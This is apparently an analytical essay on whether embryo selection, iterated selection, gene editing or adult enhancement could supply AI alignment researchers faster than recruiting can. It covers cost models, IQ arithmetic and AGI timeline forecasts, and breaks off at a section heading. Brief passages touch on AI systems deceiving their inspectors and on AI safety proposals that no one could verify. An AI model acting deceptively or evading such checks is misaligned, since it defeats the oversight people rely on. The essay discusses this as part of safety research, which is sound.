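A couple having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) may end up with as many as ten embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how embryos can be tested. The clinic takes five to ten cells from the part of each embryo that will become the placenta, and a laboratory reads their DNA. A company then calculates a *polygenic score* for each embryo by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects beforehand by comparing the DNA and test results of many thousands of adults. The parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

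The average gain in IQ over picking an embryo at random is about

gain = *c*(*n*) × SD × √(*r*²/2)

Here *c*(*n*) is the highest value to expect among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The SD of IQ is 15 points, and *r*² is the share of the population's variance that the score predicts. The formula halves *r*² because the scores of embryos with the same parents have only about half the variance of the scores of unrelated people. With five embryos and an *r*² of 0.10, the gain is

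1.163 × 15 × √0.05 ≈ 3.9 IQ points

That assumes the best embryo becomes a baby. If each embryo had only a 50% chance of doing so, many couples would end up with their second or third choice, and the average gain would fall to about 2.2 points.

Each extra embryo adds less than the last. Going from five embryos to ten raises the gain by a third, and going from ten to twenty raises it by a fifth. A more accurate genetic score can help more. *Embryo selection*, an analysis on Gwern Branwen's website, calculated that choosing from ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would add about 3 IQ points. It put the limit at about 9 points, for a score that captured everything common genetic variants can explain.

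### How well the scores predict within a family

A score that works well among strangers may work less well among embryos from one couple. Strangers with different scores often also differ in upbringing and ancestry, and the score picks up some of those differences. Siblings share parents, and each inherits a random mix of the parents' variants, so the best available test is whether the sibling with the higher score also does better on IQ tests. Recent studies differ on how much accuracy the scores lose in that test.

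The most favourable published result comes from a score developed by the company Herasight. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British research database. The score correlated with test results at 0.41 in the population and 0.36 within families, about an eighth lower. The British test is very short, so its results are noisy. After correcting for noise and adding a smaller American sample, the researchers estimated a within-family correlation of 0.45 with underlying ability. With *r* = 0.45, the formula gives 5.5 points for the best of five embryos, close to the 6 points Herasight advertises.

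Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, found a much larger loss. They used an older score and British twins from the Twins Early Development Study. In early adulthood, the score's correlation with general ability was 0.30 among unrelated people but 0.15 between fraternal twins. The loss was nearly as large in childhood and adolescence. For educational results, family socioeconomic status accounted for most of the loss.

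Herasight's score is newer, and its developers deliberately left out data on years of schooling, which predicts poorly within families. But Lin and colleagues also predicted intelligence with a score built for intelligence, so leaving out schooling can't explain the whole disagreement. Their estimate for adults is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.04, and they did not correct it for noise in the tests. Herasight has kept details of its method secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild the score to check it.

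The table applies the formula to each result.

| Basis | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Best score of 2016 | about 2 points | about 3 points |
| Lin and colleagues, within families | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Score with *r*² = 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Nucleus model, September 2026 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Herasight score, corrected for noise | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Limit for common variants | 7 | 9 |

Nucleus Genomics promotes a larger number, 14.3 points for ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) explains that this is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos. Parents who would otherwise have picked at random gain only about half of that. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and reports that it explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. With that accuracy,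 the higher-scoring of two siblings would have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American industry body, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would grow up to have the highest IQ. It recommended that the company change or drop several claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December the company was still offering intelligence predictions, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

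In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that selecting embryos for a continuous trait, such as IQ, has limited value. He reports that the benefit can be larger for diseases, where choosing the embryo with the lowest risk could cut some risks by nearly half. A gain of a few IQ points may matter little to one couple, but it could still matter to someone who wants to raise the average of a large group.

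The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most participants in the underlying studies are European. Herasight's score kept 64% of its strength among African American children. If the same proportion held within families, the gain from five embryos would be about 3.5 points instead of 5.5.

Companies sell polygenic screening of embryos in the United States, although doctors' organisations oppose it. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that the screening is not ready for clinical use and that clinics should not offer it. Its ethics committee adds in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that nobody should use it to select for nonmedical traits.

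### Repeating the choice in the laboratory

With a score as accurate as Nucleus reports, a couple would need about 1,000 embryos to gain 15 points in one step, and 10,000 would add only 3 more points. Eggs are the main constraint, since each IVF cycle requires weeks of hormones and minor surgery to collect a handful. Making eggs from stem cells, called *in vitro gametogenesis*, would remove this constraint. It already works in mice.

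It would also allow *iterated embryo selection*:

1. Make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of several donors and use them to create embryos.
2. Read the embryos' DNA and keep the ones with the highest scores.
3. Turn cells from those embryos into new eggs and sperm.
4. Combine them with eggs or sperm from other families' best embryos, and repeat.

Each round produces a new human generation without anyone growing up. If each added the 7.2 points that Nucleus expects from choosing the best of ten embryos, six or seven rounds would add about 45 points. Later rounds would probably add less, because the embryos would increasingly share the same favourable variants. Each round would also have to bring in a new set of families to avoid inbreeding. After six rounds, a child would descend from 64 donors and get less than 2% of its genes from a typical donor. Few couples would think of that child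 as theirs, so the strongest version might attract few ordinary parents.

Choosing separately among *chromosomes*, the 46 packages that hold a person's DNA, could produce a large gain in one step. If scientists could pick the better of two versions of each of 23 equal-sized chromosomes, the gain would be √23, or almost five, times the gain from picking the better of two whole embryos. Parents would have to choose from somewhat under 200 embryos to gain about as much.

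Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment before he turned to human intelligence, compares these methods in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025). He thinks several could become feasible within two decades, with much less effort than the Manhattan Project. In his view, the main obstacle is *epigenomic correction*, rather than the scores or making a cell with the desired genes. This correction means fixing the chemical marks that help determine which of a cell's genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm acquire the right marks as they develop, but a stem cell from a laboratory has the wrong ones, so an embryo made from it could have the desired genes and still fail to become a healthy baby.

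According to Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*, a few of an embryo's cells become primordial germ cells, the ancestors of eggs and sperm, about two weeks after conception. Scientists published the first reliable recipes for making similar cells from human stem cells in 2015. Between 1% and 40% of the cells convert, depending on the batch. A Harvard group has a method that skips the primordial germ cell stage. According to the Wyss Institute's *recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish*, the method's conditions seemed to start egg development even in cells from men.

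In July 2026 the startup Conception announced that it had gone further, turning cells from an ordinary blood sample into stem cells and then into miniature ovaries containing *primary oocytes*, an early stage of human eggs (Langtree 2026, *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells*). In its statement, reproduced in Human Progress' *the first early human eggs from stem cells*, the company acknowledges that it still has to grow the eggs to maturity. It would then have to show that they produce healthy children.

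A team at Oregon Health & Science University has put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs to make eggs that sperm can fertilise. The team expects refining the technique to take at least another decade, according to Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone*. The technique might help infertile couples sooner than Conception's approach, but it cannot supply thousands of embryos because each new egg uses up a donated one.

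### Editing many variants at once

Selection can only find combinations of variants that chance has produced, whereas editing could create the desired combination directly. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If 10,000 equally important variants accounted for half the variance in IQ, and each came in two equally common versions, changing one copy of one variant would add about 0.15 points. A gain of 15 points would then take 100 successful edits. Some real variants have larger effects, so the best edits would each add more than 0.15 points.

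Scientists often do not know which variants to change. A score can predict intelligence well using variants that only sit close to the ones that affect it, because people usually inherit nearby variants together. Editing these nearby variants would do nothing. If only a third of the edits hit a variant that affects intelligence, the 15-point gain would take 300 edits.

The gene-editing tool CRISPR sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, so making hundreds of edits to an embryo at once would be too risky. In *iterated multiplex editing*, scientists would make a few edits to a dish of stem cells, read the DNA, keep an undamaged cell, let it multiply and edit again. Finally, they would have to turn the cell into an egg, sperm or embryo, which requires the same epigenomic correction as repeated selection. The only known children from edited embryos, whose births in China became public in 2018,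 had edits aimed at a single gene that affects resistance to HIV. Nobody has reported a child with many edits intended to raise intelligence.

### Enhancing adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for enhanced children to grow up, and a funder could offer treatment to people who already work on alignment. However, there is little evidence that any such treatment would work. Stimulants can make healthy people more alert and slightly improve some test results, but they do not turn good researchers into exceptional ones. Brain implants have helped paralysed people regain the ability to type and speak, but nobody has shown that an implant improves reasoning in a healthy person.

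The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* includes a 2023 argument that CRISPR might significantly raise an adult's intelligence by editing the brain. Such a treatment would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, which blocks most large molecules, then reach a large share of the brain's billions of cells without provoking the immune system. Some genetic variants probably affect intelligence by guiding how the brain grows, so changing them in adulthood might have no effect. The list also includes an entry on brain interfaces, described there as speculation.

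Benson-Tilsen would switch to adult enhancement if he thought it could deliver a large gain within twenty years, but he doubts it can without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can already study millions of people whose genes differ naturally, but a scientist with a new treatment for adults has to try it, wait months or years, and then test a volunteer who may have improved only through practice. Animal experiments can help show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it makes people better at mathematics. Developing the treatment could therefore require many slow experiments.

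### What a higher average would do at the top

A modest rise in a group's average IQ greatly increases the number of exceptional people in it. Four SDs above average is an IQ of 160. The table shows the effect of raising a group's average while its spread stays the same.

| Rise in average IQ | Share above 160 | Compared with now | Births needed for 100 such people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 31,600 | 1 | 3.2 million |
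| 7.2 points | 1 in 4,600 | 7 times | 460,000 |
| 15 points | 1 in 740 | 43 times | 74,000 |
| 30 points | 1 in 44 | 720 times | 4,400 |
| 45 points | 1 in 6 | 5,000 times | 630 |

The United States has roughly 74,000 to 100,000 IVF births a year. If all those parents used the best current score to choose from ten embryos, it would take about five years to produce 100 people with IQs above 160, a tiny addition to the many already alive. With a 45-point rise in IQ, 630 births would be enough, and a single large hospital could deliver that many babies in a few months.

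The 15-point row is more believable than the 45-point row. If each SD of the polygenic score adds about 6.6 points, as the better recent results imply, a gain of 15 points requires a score a little over 2 SDs above average. About one person in 90 already has such a score, and Lin and colleagues found no sign that prediction changes between low and high scores. A gain of 45 points requires a score almost 7 SDs above average. Probably nobody alive has one, so researchers can't check whether the genetic effects are still additive at that level.

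The score may also become less accurate over repeated rounds of selection. Each time cells make eggs or sperm, they shuffle their DNA, which separates some of the variants in the score from the nearby variants that affect the trait. Researchers could normally correct for this by testing people and updating the score, but the embryos in the intermediate rounds never grow into people who can be tested.

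Harmful side effects could grow as well. Variants associated with higher IQ and more education are also associated with a slightly higher risk of anorexia. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* replies that parents whose child gets into Harvard aren't dismayed that clever children have a slightly higher risk of anorexia. That is a reasonable answer for a gain of 5 IQ points, but at 45 points a side effect that grew in proportion would be nine times as large, and it might grow faster.

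Even the calculation for a 15-point gain is sensitive to small errors. Selection makes a group slightly more alike, and if this lowered the standard deviation from 15 to 14, producing 100 people above 160 would take about 153,000 births instead of 74,000.

Research ability would also rise by fewer SDs than IQ. If IQ correlates at 0.3 to 0.5 with performance and the whole correlation is causal, a rise of 3 SDs in IQ would raise performance by 0.9 to 1.5 SDs. In a field where the natural logarithm of output has an SD of 1, the enhanced group would produce 2.5 to 4.5 times as much per person as an unenhanced one. That is a large gain for a group average, and the best members would do far better, but it is not enough to make all 630 children as capable as Einstein.

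### How long each method would take

Embryo methods would take time to develop, and the children would then need about 20 to 25 years to grow up and learn a field. A prodigy might start sooner, but most historical geniuses made their first major contributions in their twenties.

| Method | Time to develop | Time to grow up or recover | First researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | None | 20 to 25 years | About 2046 to 2051 |
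| Repeated selection or many edits | 10 to 30 years | 20 to 25 years | About 2056 to 2081 |
| Enhancing adults | Unknown, perhaps decades | Months to years | Unknown |

The first child born from an embryo chosen by polygenic selection, which the parents used for health, is about six. Open selection for IQ began in 2025. The estimate of 10 to 30 years for the stronger embryo methods takes its lower end from the Oregon team's minimum and its upper end from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who expects these methods to be widely used in 15 to 30 years. He adds at least 20 years for the children to grow up and a few more for them to solve anything, for a total of 40 or 50 years.

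More money could speed up the laboratory work but would do little to shorten the time the children need to grow up. Extra caution would make the whole process longer. If regulators wanted to see the first few children reach the age of ten before allowing more, the main group would be born a decade later.

### The case for trying anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers because they think alignment has to work the first time. Most scientists can try an idea and revise it when it fails. *Why would making humans smarter help?* contrasts them with Einstein, who worked out general relativity from sparse evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat more capable than Einstein could reliably get theories right from so little evidence. They would need to understand minds well enough to design a superintelligent system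 deliberately, instead of growing one through training as companies do now.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that more capable people could be useful beyond solving alignment. They could write better treaties and regulations, and they could speed up progress in medicine and other sciences, which would weaken the argument for rushing to build superhuman AI. The paper wants governments to pursue several alternatives to AI, and enhancement is the most promising one it has identified so far.

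Benson-Tilsen makes a broader version of this argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification). He argues that building an AI that causes havoc is much easier than building one that turns out well, just as cutting a patient is easier than performing surgery. Someone who only wants a powerful system can learn from each failure, but someone who wants a safe one may get only one attempt. More intelligence should therefore help the person trying to build a safe system more.

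Critics have asked him whether many of the enhanced people would build more powerful AI. He accepts that they might, but argues that if society directs so many of its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem that will take intelligence to solve. He also expects very able people to see the danger more easily, and thinks AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly more capable than themselves.

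The record so far gives limited support to that hope. Bengio and LeCun, for example, still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. Many of the most capable people in the field understand the warnings and build the systems anyway, some because they believe a rival would otherwise build them first. Greater intelligence would not remove that incentive. Benson-Tilsen also doubts the sincerity of critics who think society misuses talent but do not devote themselves to fixing it, though they can be right about the problem without working on it.

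He has a better answer to the objection that enhancement would come too late. Suppose that each year, if no fatal AI system has arrived yet, there is a 5% chance that one will, and that enhanced people would eventually end the danger. If they did so after 40 years instead of 50, humanity's chance of surviving until then would rise from 7.7% to 12.9%. This gain depends on the enhanced people succeeding, but the argument does not require confidence that AI will take decades.

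Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement would be safest if it were widely available, because the majority could then restrain a reckless minority. But D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't buy.

### Would enhanced people be easier to trust than AI?

Millidge thinks enhancement would replace one alignment problem with a harder one. If society came to depend on people far more intelligent than everyone else, their values would matter as much as an AI system's. He sees little reason to expect those values to be good, because people want power and status, some deceive others skilfully, and power tends to make people worse.

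Millidge adds that engineers have much better tools for dealing with an AI system than anyone has for dealing with a person. They can choose everything it learns from, read some of its reasoning and look inside it for signs of deception. If something goes wrong, they can return to an earlier copy and train it differently, and a company can copy a well-behaved system as often as it likes. None of this is possible with people. An experiment on how genes affect character would take about 20 years, and each child would turn out differently. He asks what anyone would do if a tenth of an enhanced generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, since society cannot switch them off or retrain them.

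Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. People have long experience judging who is kind, and most can explain their reasons in terms others understand. An AI that talks like a person may be nothing like one internally. To reduce the risk of a power grab, Yudkowsky and Soares would start with people who are visibly altruistic, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in an institution with good incentives.

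Part of the disagreement is about scale. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a group modestly more capable than the best scientists alive, while Millidge has in mind people with IQs of 300 or more. If each cost $100,000, a trillion dollars a year could produce ten million of them annually. The argument from shared brains is strong for the modestly enhanced group, because people near that level have already lived and the great majority were not dangerous, but it is much weaker for people with combinations of genes that have never occurred before. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's reply therefore has a reason to stop at moderate enhancement, even if the technology allows more.

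Millidge also argues that people learn most of their moral values from their culture, largely through language, which is why language models can learn them too. If he is right, enhanced children who grow up in ordinary families should absorb the same values as their neighbours. But a child or an AI system can understand those values perfectly and still ignore them. The underlying disagreement is about whether it is safer to rely on a familiar kind of mind that nobody can inspect or an unfamiliar one that engineers can partly inspect. Millidge concedes that enhancement has the advantage of giving the public 10 to 20 years to watch the first children grow up before they have much power.

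### Persuading people who do not exist yet

Even if enhanced people were trustworthy, they would choose their own careers. After a 15-point rise, 74,000 births would produce 100 people with IQs above 160. If they got tenure at research-intensive universities as often as the Duke children did (4.3%), about four would become such professors, across all subjects. Getting 100 such professors would take 1.7 million births after a 15-point rise, or about 15,000 after a 45-point rise. If one in ten of those professors chose alignment, that would make ten alignment researchers.

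Parents could encourage an interest in alignment, and an organisation could offer scholarships, but raising children to solve a particular problem would be unfair to them and might put them off it. Anyone who wanted their help in the 2050s would have to interest them in a problem they did not choose and offer them a good place to work on it, as Tsimerman is doing now with other very able people. AI companies, if they still existed, would compete for the same people.

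Adult enhancement largely avoids this difficulty. A funder could offer the treatment first to volunteers who have done alignment research for years, and they would probably keep doing that research. Unlike embryos, they could also decide for themselves whether to accept the medical risks.

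## The two routes compared by cost, timing and ceiling

Suppose a donor sets aside $1 billion at the start of 2027 and could spend it on either route. One formula covers both:

expected contribution = people reached × chance each works on alignment × productivity × years worked before the deadline

The deadline is the moment somebody builds an AI system too capable for anyone to correct if alignment has failed. One unit of contribution is a year's work by an average alignment researcher.

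### What goes into the model

In the low case for recruiting, the donor pays Colbourn's figure of $5 million a year. The recruits are 2.9 times as productive as the average researcher in their own field, but they lose 70% of that productivity by changing field, and they leave after three years. In the high case, they accept $1 million a year and are as productive as the top 1% of physicists, at 7 times the average. Changing field reduces their productivity by 40% for the first three years and has no effect after that.

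The low case for creating researchers uses the embryo selection that companies already sell. Choosing among ten embryos adds 7.2 IQ points on average, and the model counts only the people who end up above 160. In the high case, half the money pays for laboratory work that succeeds within ten years, and the other half pays for 5,000 births with a gain of 45 points.

| | Recruiting, low | Recruiting, high | Creating, low | Creating, high |
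|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 200 (assumed) | 200 (assumed) | 2.2, from 10,000 births at $100,000 each (price assumed) | 5,000, at $100,000 each (price assumed) |
| Chance of working on alignment | 5% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 0.43% (Duke tenure rate × an assumed one in ten) | 1% (assumed) |
| Productivity | 0.9 (assumes physics figures carry over) | 4.2 for three years, then 7 (same assumption) | 7 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) |
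| Start of work | Mid-2027 (assumed) | Mid-2027 (assumed) | 2053 (assumed) | 2057 (assumed) |
| Years worked | At most 3 (assumed) | At most 20 (assumed) | Until the deadline | Until the deadline |
| Total cost | $150 million | $800 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The last column uses deliberately generous assumptions. Only about one in six of these people would have an IQ above 160. If only they went into alignment, at the low case's rate of 0.43%, the average chance across the whole group would be about 0.07%. The assumed 1% is about 15 times that. The assumed productivity of 20 lies between 4.5, the higher estimate for an enhanced group as a whole, and about 30, which would require the group's alignment researchers to stand out from it as much as the best recruits stand out from their own group.

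| Deadline (start of year) | Recruiting, low | Recruiting, high | Creating, low | Creating, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 23 | 420 | 0 | 0 |
| 2040 | 27 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2060 | 27 | 5,300 | 0.5 | 3,000 |

Enhanced children would contribute nothing before the 2050s, even if everything goes well. In the high case, they would then add 1,000 units a year, overtake the recruits in 2062 and reach a total of 13,000 units by 2070.

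By 2060, a unit of work costs about $150,000 by recruiting researchers and $330,000 by creating enhanced ones in the high cases. In the low cases, it costs $5.6 million by recruiting and about $2 billion by creating.

The high case for recruiting is nearly 200 times the low case. Acceptance differs by a factor of four between the two cases, while productivity and length of stay each differ by a factor of about seven. Persuading recruits to stay for twenty years therefore adds more than persuading four times as many to come. The model doesn't adjust for recruits who would have moved into alignment anyway. If half of them would have, the donor is responsible for only half the total.

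An enhancement treatment for adults would change the timing. If one became available in 2045 and made 100 existing researchers 50% more productive (all three numbers are assumptions), it would add the equivalent of 750 researcher-years of work by 2060.

### When the deadline might fall

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later.

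In June this year Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, and by October in two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). He sets a high standard for it. His proposed "Einstein test" is whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an even faster pace. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice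 as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

The longest forecasts come from a survey of AI experts in April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

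These experts may be too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated it most. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast also took one to three times as long as he expects, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035, though a pattern found in short forecasts may not hold for his longer one.

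A donor can combine the forecasts by giving each deadline a probability. The table uses the high case for both routes, and its probabilities are assumptions.

| Donor's view | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | Recruiting | Creating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AI soon | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1,100 | 150 |
| Expects AI late | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3,700 | 1,500 |

Even for the donor who expects AI soon, more than two thirds of the recruits' expected work comes from the 20% chance that the deadline is later, which is a reason to offer long contracts.

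### What a delay would be worth

Supporters of enhancement reply that it still has value even if dangerous AI is forecast to arrive soon. If the chance of a fatal AI system were 10% each year, twice the figure in Benson-Tilsen's example, ending the danger after 40 years instead of 50 would raise the chance of surviving until it ends from 0.5% to 1.5%. They also point out that very few people work on enhancement, so an extra person or dollar may speed up that work more than alignment research.

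A negotiated slowdown could also push the deadline back. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe its central step as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely.

In the model, that decade raises the recruits' contribution from 420 units to 3,200 in the high case. Enhanced children still contribute nothing, because the first would be only three years old in 2040. They would need a delay of nearly 30 years to contribute, and long agreements are fragile. Assuming a deal has a 35% chance of collapsing in each five-year period, it has a 42% chance of lasting ten years and a 7.5% chance of lasting thirty.

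But enhancement also gives a halt a purpose. If governments stop AI development and nobody makes progress on alignment before it resumes, the danger will be just as great as before. People who expect ordinary researchers to make no progress, however long the halt lasts, would therefore want enhancement research to begin at once.

### Whether any recruitment budget could be enough

The model adds contributions together, so enough average researchers can always replace an exceptional one. According to the *ceiling argument*, this is false if solving alignment takes more ability than anyone alive has. Researchers below that level would then contribute nothing to the solution, and a larger budget would only fund more failed attempts.

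*Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that nothing in nature guarantees that people can solve the problems they face. Some may be too hard for the best human scientists, or too hard to solve in time. Yudkowsky goes further in a passage quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, guessing that if unenhanced alignment researchers had a hundred years to work, the effort would end with one who "picks out a plausible-sounding non-solution and kills everyone".

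Suppose that the relevant ability follows a bell curve and that enhancement raises a group's average by 3 standard deviations. This table shows roughly how many people would reach various thresholds, measured from today's average.

| Ability needed | Living people who have it | Expected number among 5,000 enhanced people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 SDs | 2,400 | 114 |
| 6 SDs | 8 | 7 |
| 7 SDs | 0.01 | 0.16 |
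| 9 SDs | None, almost certainly | None, almost certainly |

If alignment requires ability at 5 SDs, recruiting is better, because there are thousands of suitable people and they are already adults. At 7 SDs, there is only about a 1% chance that anyone alive is able enough, while 5,000 births would have a 15% chance of producing someone who is. At 9 SDs, neither route works. The ceiling argument therefore supports a programme of 5,000 births only if the required ability falls in the narrow band between the most able living person (about 6.3 SDs) and the most able enhanced one (about 6.7). A million births would raise the top of the band to about 7.9 SDs and cost $100 billion.

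The bell curve may well be inaccurate this far from the mean, and alignment might depend more on creativity or honesty with oneself than on anything IQ tests measure. But anyone who thinks the problem is too hard for every living person still needs a reason to think the people enhancement could produce could solve it.

The main reply to the ceiling argument is that the ablest living people have barely worked on alignment. In 1941, more than three quarters of America's top physicists had taken part in war research. Only a handful of comparable people work on AI safety, and several of them have done so for less than a year. Many newcomers have had only a few months of training.

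Pessimists answer that the field has grown enormously, but most newcomers work on easier, related problems. Optimists can reply that this shows a lack of direction, which hiring managers also report.

Another example with invented numbers shows why the record so far is weak evidence about whether living people can solve alignment. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that they can. If they can, the small effort to date had a 15% chance of producing clear progress. If they can't, it had a 5% chance of producing apparent progress. Seeing no progress should lower the donor's confidence only from 50% to 47%. A serious five-year effort by the best people might have a 60% chance of clear progress if living people can solve the problem, and a 10% chance of apparent progress if they can't. Failure of that effort should lower the donor's confidence from 50% to 31%, while success should raise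 it to 86%.

Some results would be informative sooner:

- Independent groups of very able people might arrive at the same definition of a trustworthy AI system. This would suggest that the concepts are within reach.
- A funder could give researchers alignment proposals containing known but hidden flaws. If the best researchers found nearly all of them, there would be less reason to fear that they would accept a plausible non-solution. If even the best missed most of them, Yudkowsky's guess would look better.
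- Researchers' ability might make a large difference on small parts of the problem and none on the central part, where everyone fails. That is what a ceiling would look like, although bad direction could look the same.

These tests all use living researchers, so recruiting is also the way to find out whether recruiting can work.

### How both routes could speed up capabilities

The model leaves out harm. Suppose that 4 of the 40 recruits in the high case later take jobs in capabilities research. Recruiting would still do more good than harm unless each of those four did at least nine times as much harm as each alignment researcher does good. But a retreat also introduces people to AI companies. If 16 of the 160 people who turned the funder down then joined one, 20 people would be working on capabilities, and the break-even ratio would fall from 9 to 1.8.

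Enhancing people is riskier than recruiting researchers because the funder cannot choose what careers enhanced people take up. If 1% of 5,000 enhanced people work on alignment and 5% on capabilities, there will be 50 alignment researchers and 250 capabilities researchers. The programme then does net harm if each capabilities researcher does more than a fifth as much harm as an alignment researcher does good. These percentages are assumptions, but enhancement would still be the riskier route if they changed a lot.

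Recruiters can reduce the risk by looking for people who already work on capabilities, since each hire also takes someone away from that work. They can also offer contracts long enough that recruits do not have to look for another job just as they become valuable to AI companies.

Benson-Tilsen uses a reversal test to make a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. Almost nobody thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so an increase would probably help. The weakness is that a real programme would give only some people greater ability, at a particular time, and the effect on risk depends on what jobs are open to them.

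Those jobs may be different by the 2050s. If nobody has built an uncontrollable AI system by then, one likely reason is that governments have restricted capabilities research, which would give enhanced people fewer chances to do harm than a mathematician has today. But if progress has just been slow, AI companies would have strong reasons to hire enhanced people.

### AI systems as a third supply of research ability

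A donor can also buy research from AI systems, which are improving faster than either route could supply people. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of the research taste that hiring managers find scarce. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each person or model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip.

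Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

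These problems came with a quick and reliable score, which the central problem of alignment lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two earlier models fell by about half, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result mattered. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

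None of the 540 AI solutions classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human solutions.

The test also gave everyone the problem to work on. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise reports that people still set the agenda for AI systems in mathematics and science, suggest initial strategies and make sense of the results. If people keep that role, AI makes good judgement more valuable. Suppose a share *s* of a researcher's time goes on choosing problems and judging results, and AI does everything else *k* times as fast. Then

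speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If *s* is a fifth and *k* is 10, she works 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only make her five times as fast, because she would still have to choose and judge. A colleague who chooses and judges just as well in half the time gets 11% more done than she does without AI, and 56% more when both use it. But an exceptional person whose advantage is proving theorems quickly loses most of that advantage with AI.

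In alignment, this leaves people to define what a safe system is, decide which proofs or experiments are relevant to that definition, and notice when an impressive result is not. AI systems may learn these skills too. Jaffe and Sherburn mention that Anthropic researchers tested whether AI models can judge AI safety proposals, but the test compares the models' judgements with experts' preferences, not with how the research turned out. Where experts disagree about what matters, a model could score well by sharing their mistakes.

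Yudkowsky and Soares would not rely on AI to solve the central problem. They argue that an AI capable of solving it would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposal was safe. If they are right, a superhuman AI researcher would bring the deadline closer but could not be trusted to replace people. If one arrived at the end of 2027, the 40 recruits in the high case would have contributed only 84 units by then.

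### Where the routes help each other and where they compete

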